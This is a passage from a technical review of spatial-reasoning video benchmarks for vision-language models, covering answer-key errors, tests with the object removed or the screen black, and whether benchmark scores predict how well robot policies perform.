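Three of the four fine-tuned models keep at least half of their gain, so fine-tuning teaches more than how to answer one benchmark's questions. VLM-3R, which started from a 7B model and also has an added geometry network, scores 50.1 with 32 frames. LLaVA-Video-72B, which is ten times the size of that 7B model, scores 38.5 with the same number of frames. This supports the view that training matters more than size, although nearly half of VLM-3R's gain comes from absolute distance, on which the 7B model scored 1.5.

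However, increasing Spatial-MLLM's training data from 135,000 to 820,000 samples of the same kind raises its average by 3.5 points on VSI-Bench but only 0.4 on ReVSI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the training labels limit these models, because developers generated most of the training questions the same way as VSI-Bench's.

A different kind of training may carry over better. *S-Agent* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on records of GPT-5.4 successfully answering spatial questions using tools for finding objects and measuring depth. The 8B model's ReVSI score rose from 49.1 to 52.8, almost level with the untrained 32B model's 53.3. Giving the 8B model the tools without the training raised its score only to 49.5.

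### Videos with the object removed

The team knew which frames show each object, so they could remove those frames. If a question asks how many pillows there are and the model receives 16 frames without any, the right answer is zero. They also tested the models on completely black videos. The table gives the percentage of 997 counting questions that each model answered with zero.

| Model | Object removed | Black video |
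|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 34.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50.5 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 14.7 | 17.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 47.7 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 45.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.8 | 99.8 |
| The same after Visual Spatial Tuning | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When the object is missing, larger models do clearly better than smaller ones in the Qwen3-VL family and slightly worse in the other two families. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 scored nearly the same on VSI-Bench's counting questions, but InternVL3.5 usually answers "2" when shown a black screen, and "2" is the right answer to about half of those questions.

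All six fine-tuned models answered only 0 to 8% of questions correctly when the object was missing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models disregard the video. That conclusion is too strong, because questions generated using VSI-Bench's method never have zero as the answer. A model trained on thousands of them may have learned never to answer zero, but could still count properly when the object is present. Either explanation would be a problem for a robot checking whether any pans are left on the stove.

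The team repeated the black-video test with object sizes. Here a model that relies on the video should fail.

| Family | Real video, by size | Black video, by size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | 65.3, 68.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B and 38B | 65.0, 70.2 | 50.3, 48.6 |

InternVL3.5 keeps 69 to 77% of its score without seeing the video, even on a benchmark designed to make typical sizes less useful for guessing. Seeing the video adds 14.7 points at 8B and 21.6 at 38B, so the larger model seems to get more from it. Qwen3-VL's near-zero scores are harder to interpret. They show that it doesn't guess a typical size when the screen is black, but it may still rely on typical sizes once it recognises an object such as a sofa.

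### Questions that the frames can't answer

Unlike ReVSI, *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps unanswerable questions and rewards models for declining to answer them. It has 1,328 questions from general long-video tests, rewritten without answer options. Annotators wrote a separate answer for each frame count tested, from 64 to 1,024. If the frames don't contain the evidence, the correct response is that the video doesn't provide enough information. The published scores imply that this is the correct response to about 38% of the questions at 64 frames.

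| Model, 64 frames | Right on answerable questions | Declines when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 35.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 30.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 45.0 | 60.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 38.6 | 5.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 44.7 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 38.0 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 40.8 | 1.0 |

On answerable questions, the largest model in each family beats the smallest by 2 to 6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads the 7B model by 11 points overall, but nearly all of that lead comes from declining to answer more often. An ordinary benchmark counts every refusal as an error, so it would show almost no benefit from size in this family, even if the 72B model is better at noticing when evidence is missing. The 72B model may instead just be more cautious, since it gets fewer answerable questions right than the 32B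 model.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt. The standard prompt includes an instruction not to guess. When Yu and colleagues removed it, most of the models that had been declining did so about half as often. Two teams testing models on the same videos with different prompts could therefore find different effects of model size.

### Errors in a test of exact measurement

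Like VSI-Bench, *STI-Bench* (2025) has a faulty answer key. It asks for exact quantities, such as how far a camera moved or how fast a car was going, in over 300 videos of rooms, streets and tabletops. At publication the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 41% right, with five options per question. *RESTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the answers from the original datasets. It excluded 282 of the 2,064 questions because they had no single checkable answer. For the remaining 1,782, it kept the old answer value for 652, corrected it for 547, and recalculated it under a clearer definition for 583.

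Some of the errors were simple. In one question the camera turned by 8.03 degrees and one option was 8 degrees, but the key gave 0 degrees. Others affected whole tasks. For questions about where an object is in relation to the camera, the original calculation for indoor scenes mixed two coordinate systems. This placed one table 9.15 metres from its real position, so a model that located the table perfectly would have been marked wrong.

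The answer options also made the correct answers easier to guess. On 1,129 questions with numerical options, always choosing the middle value scores 46.9%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Qwen2.5-VL scores 32.3 on STI-Bench at 7B and 40.7 at 72B, but the larger model may measure better or may choose middle values more often. RESTI includes no model scores that could show which explanation is right. It also did not relabel the source datasets, so it may contain the kind of errors that ReVSI corrects.

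*From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B on parts of both corrected benchmarks. The model scores 21.3 on 775 indoor questions from RESTI, barely above guessing, but 41.6 on the original STI-Bench. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the original also includes streets and tabletops. On 823 ReVSI questions, the model scores 55.9.

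The team then added a text description of the true scene geometry, with each object's position and dimensions and the camera's path. The scores rose to 77.3 on RESTI and 76.2 on ReVSI. Object count rose from 58.2 to 93.1 and object size from 67.9 to 100, so nearly all the errors on those two tasks came from failing to extract the geometry from the video. Absolute distance rose only from 54.5 to 58.4, because the model kept measuring between objects' centres when the question asked for the gap between their nearest surfaces. Software given the same geometry reproduced every official ReVSI answer on absolute distance and relative direction, so a perfect observer could now get full marks on those two tasks, at least by the benchmark's own labels.

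If larger models perceive better, giving a model the true geometry should help a small model more than a large one, particularly on counting and size. But the team tested only the 32B model this way.

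## Do benchmark scores predict how well an agent acts?

Even with a perfect answer key, most embodied benchmarks would only test how well a model answers questions about a video that someone else recorded. Their developers justify them as useful for robots and drones, which have to act on what they see. Several teams have now given different vision-language models control of the same robot to test whether those with higher benchmark scores complete more tasks.

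### What a recorded video leaves out

A robot controls its own camera, so a model that perceives poorly may still do well if it looks again when it needs to. A model that answers questions well about a complete scan of a room may never point the camera at the right shelf.

A robot's errors also accumulate. In Calvin, a simulated tabletop, a robot arm gets five instructions in a row, and a failure ends the sequence. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an arm controlled by Qwen3-VL-2B completed the first task 94% of the time and all five 71% of the time. With Kosmos-2, an older 1.7B model, the success rates were 88% and 41%. Qwen3-VL-2B's lead grew from 6.5 points on the first task to 30 points on all five. If every task were equally hard and failures were independent, the success rates on all five would be 75% and 52%. The later tasks are evidently harder, perhaps because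 the arm starts each one from wherever the last one left it.

Video benchmarks measure accuracy but not response time, which also affects how well an agent acts. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning while controlling a robot. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeds 74.4% of the time at a very high reasoning effort and 21.9% at low effort. On the longest tasks, a third of its attempts end because it has used up its budget of 256,000 tokens. A simulator normally waits for the next action, but real objects can keep moving while the model reasons. A larger backbone also takes longer per token, and *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) notes that developers prefer smaller backbones for robots that must react in real time on their own hardware.

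A robot must also keep judging its own work. *MotorMind* (2026) lists three questions a model must answer repeatedly: what to do next, whether the last action made progress, and whether the current step is complete. On 80 test questions of each kind, one robotics model with 3 billion active parameters got 19%, 44% and 50% right, respectively. If the questions about completion have yes-or-no answers, 50% is no better than guessing.

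### Nine models in the same robot policy

A policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses its movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues made nine such policies that differ only in the vision-language model. They added one token to each model's input and a small network that turns the model's output for that token into the next few arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters. The team then trained the whole of each policy on recorded robot movements.

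The policies were tested in three simulators. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed out of five. SimplerEnv has four tasks with 24 attempts each, and the policies tested there were trained on recordings of a real robot. The LIBERO score covers only the ten longest tasks, with 50 attempts each.

| Backbone | Calvin (of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO, long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
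| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B (3B active) | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma 1, 3B | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 1.7B | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

The team compared these results with each model's general benchmark score, which for the Qwen models is the average of 18 tests, including VSI-Bench and BLINK. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. With only nine models, a correlation between about −0.67 and 0.67 could easily be chance, so the two negative figures are not evidence that models with higher benchmark scores act worse.

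The Calvin correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes largely from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three. The team did not have scores on all 18 tests for those three, so it estimated their general scores, using four tests for the two PaliGemma models and one for Kosmos-2, and then lowered all three estimates. Among the Qwen models, the smallest has the highest Calvin score.

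These policies lack information that most robots have. Each receives one small image at a time and no data on the position of its own arm. ThinkAct, a policy that another team built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, does receive the arm's position and scores 70.9 on the long LIBERO tasks, 26 points more than the policy in the table with the same backbone. ThinkAct's training also differs, but the gap is twice as large as any between the nine backbones. An arm working at a table also doesn't need the layout of a flat, so a weak correlation here doesn't show that VSI-Bench is useless for a robot that moves through rooms.

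### Does a larger backbone make a better policy?

Qwen3-VL 8B does slightly worse than the 2B model on Calvin, 9 points better on SimplerEnv and 10 points worse on LIBERO. The whole gain on SimplerEnv comes from one task, putting a carrot on a plate, where successes rise from 5 to 14 out of 24. The loss on LIBERO is too large to be luck across 500 attempts per model, though a second training run might give a different result.

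Other teams disagree about whether larger or more capable backbones give better policies. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports that more capable backbones generally do, with Qwen3-VL-4B ahead of the 2B model. *VLA Foundry* (2026) also credits a "stronger and larger" backbone for an improvement, but replacing the backbone of its own 1.7B policy with Qwen3-VL-2B changed the pretraining much more than the size. On real robots, *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 and found that larger backbones were not always better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only the PaliGemma 2 policy ever folded a shirt.

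Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much of the backbone each team trains. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) tested three backbones on LIBERO twice, once training only the part that produces movements and once training the whole model.

| Backbone | Only the action part trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| NEO-VLA 2B | 90.9 | 95.3 |

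The 4B model leads Qwen's 2B model by 5 points when the backbones are frozen, but by only 0.2 points after full training. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain even the 5-point gap. NEO-VLA, which has no separate vision encoder, outperforms the model twice its size both with a frozen backbone and after full training. *ScaleVLA* (2026) trains only the action side, for backbones from 2B to 552B. This makes very large backbones practical to test, but it tests the features a model already has, not what it could learn from robot data.

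Differences in performance between finished policies also have other causes. Shen and colleagues list the action part, the robot data and the training recipe among them, so they tested frozen features instead.

### Features for answering and features for acting

Pretraining on pictures and text helps a robot. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-VL architecture from random weights, the Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 at 3B and from 4.06 to 1.77 at 7B. But the pretrained features need a lot of adjustment. The 7B model scored only 2.82 when its vision encoder was frozen during robot training, far below the fully trained 3B model's 3.86.

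The team concludes that vision, not language, is the bottleneck. The freezing experiment can't show this, because on the language side they froze only the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word), not the language backbone. A second experiment is more convincing. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a real robot's movements from real pictures, then built a policy with the vision encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv stayed at about 28% when the first step had changed only the language model, but rose to 45.7% when it had also changed the encoder. This may help explain why size made so little difference, since the encoder hardly grows from Qwen3-VL's 2B model to its 30B one.

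Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, propose a way to measure how well a model's features suit control before anyone trains a policy. They take N recordings of a robot at work. For each recording i, they find the k others whose pictures and instructions have the most similar features inside the model (the set S) and the k others with the most similar arm movements (the set M), usually with k = 10. The basic measure is the average overlap:

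$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |S_i \cap M_i|$$

If three of the ten neighbours match on average, the overlap is 0.3. The published scores use a normalised version. A high overlap means that scenes the model represents similarly also require similar movements.

Across eight of the backbones from *VLM4VLA*, this measure has a correlation of 0.68 with success on SimplerEnv, while question-answering scores have a correlation of −0.15. The −0.15 does not independently support Zhang and colleagues, because it is calculated from their policies' results. The 0.68 is promising but uncertain, because with eight unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. On real robots, the measure's correlation with success is 0.83, but this is based on only five policies.

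### Does spatial training improve control?

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 332,000 spatial questions about indoor scenes. Its VSI-Bench performance improved by about 15%, but its Calvin score barely changed (3.85 against 3.86). Six other kinds of extra training, including pointing, robot questions and depth maps, lowered the Calvin score slightly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vlaser*, found a similar result with a different model and larger benchmark gains. They trained InternVL3-2B on questions about space, objects and planning, which raised its VSI-Bench score from 31.5 to 57.5 and its average on 12 embodied benchmarks from 15.2 to 45.3. They then turned the model into a robot policy. They also tried training on a different set of questions, which they wrote about images from the robot's own setting.

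| Simulated test, success in % | Original model | General embodied questions | Questions from the robot's own setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 41.8 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Google robot, usual scenes | 64.0 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| Google robot, altered scenes | 54.7 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| Two-armed robot | 55.8 | 54.5 | 67.5 |

The general questions, which greatly changed the benchmark scores, changed control scores by −3 to +5 points. Questions from the robot's own setting helped on all four tests, and their topic made little difference. On the WidowX arm, the score was 62.6 with planning and general questions alone, 60.8 with spatial questions, and 62.0 with questions about where things are in the picture. The team thinks the model mainly adapted to the robot's camera images.

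Two of the projects that support spatial training also report better control. In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, Yang and colleagues turned Qwen2.5-VL-3B into a LIBERO policy that writes each movement as a series of special tokens, with 256 possible values for each part of the movement. After 2,500 training steps, the version with spatial training succeeded 61.7% of the time and the original 53.1%. After 10,000 steps, the lead had shrunk by about two thirds, with success rates of 70.8% and 67.9%. Spatial training seems to have helped the policy learn faster, which is useful when robot data are scarce, but it may not raise the success rate a fully trained policy reaches. The comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of extra training on non-spatial data.

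In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, InternVL3-8B controls a simulated arm directly, without robot training. The tasks come from the spatial part of EmbodiedBench, which tests models as agents, and the instructions use words such as "left" and "rear". With the standard prompt, which supplies the objects' positions in the picture, spatial training raised success from 10.4% to 16.6%. With extra hints about which object is which, it raised success from 20.8% to 33.3%. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 48 tasks, which would make the gains three tasks and six. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better with both prompts, succeeding on 37.5% and 45.8% of tasks, although its published VSI-Bench scores are no higher than 48 and the spatially trained model scores 68.8.

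These results conflict less than they seem to, because spatial training helped most when the policy had little or no robot training and barely or not at all when it had plenty. The use of simulators can't explain the difference, since all four projects ran their control tests in them.

### Where the scores do track success

A model can also act as a planner that picks ready-made actions one at a time, such as going to the fridge or picking up a plate, while other software handles the movements. *Vlaser* includes two such tests in simulated homes, ALFRED and Habitat. Across the 17 models in its main comparison, VSI-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.69 with average success on the two tests, calculated here from the published scores. Without the two models that never succeeded, the correlation is still 0.66.

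VSI-Bench scores give some indication of how well agents move through homes and choose their next step, but they don't reliably predict how an individual model will do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 47.0 on VSI-Bench and completes 66% of the tasks, while the 8B Vlaser model scores 60.3 and completes 45%. Stronger models also tend to do better on everything, so much of the correlation could come from general ability rather than spatial perception.

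Size helps more consistently in planning than in arm control. InternVL3's average success rises from 7% at 2B to 21% at 8B, and after the Vlaser training, which included planning tasks from Habitat, it rises from 37% to 45%. Qwen2.5-VL gains only a point from 3B to 7B. The training helped more than the extra parameters did, since the trained 2B model beats the untrained 8B one. The trained 2B model also beats the trained 8B model on three of four tests that ask a model to point to an object or place in a picture, a task much closer to pure perception. The larger model's advantage in planning therefore probably comes more from choosing the next step than from seeing the room better.
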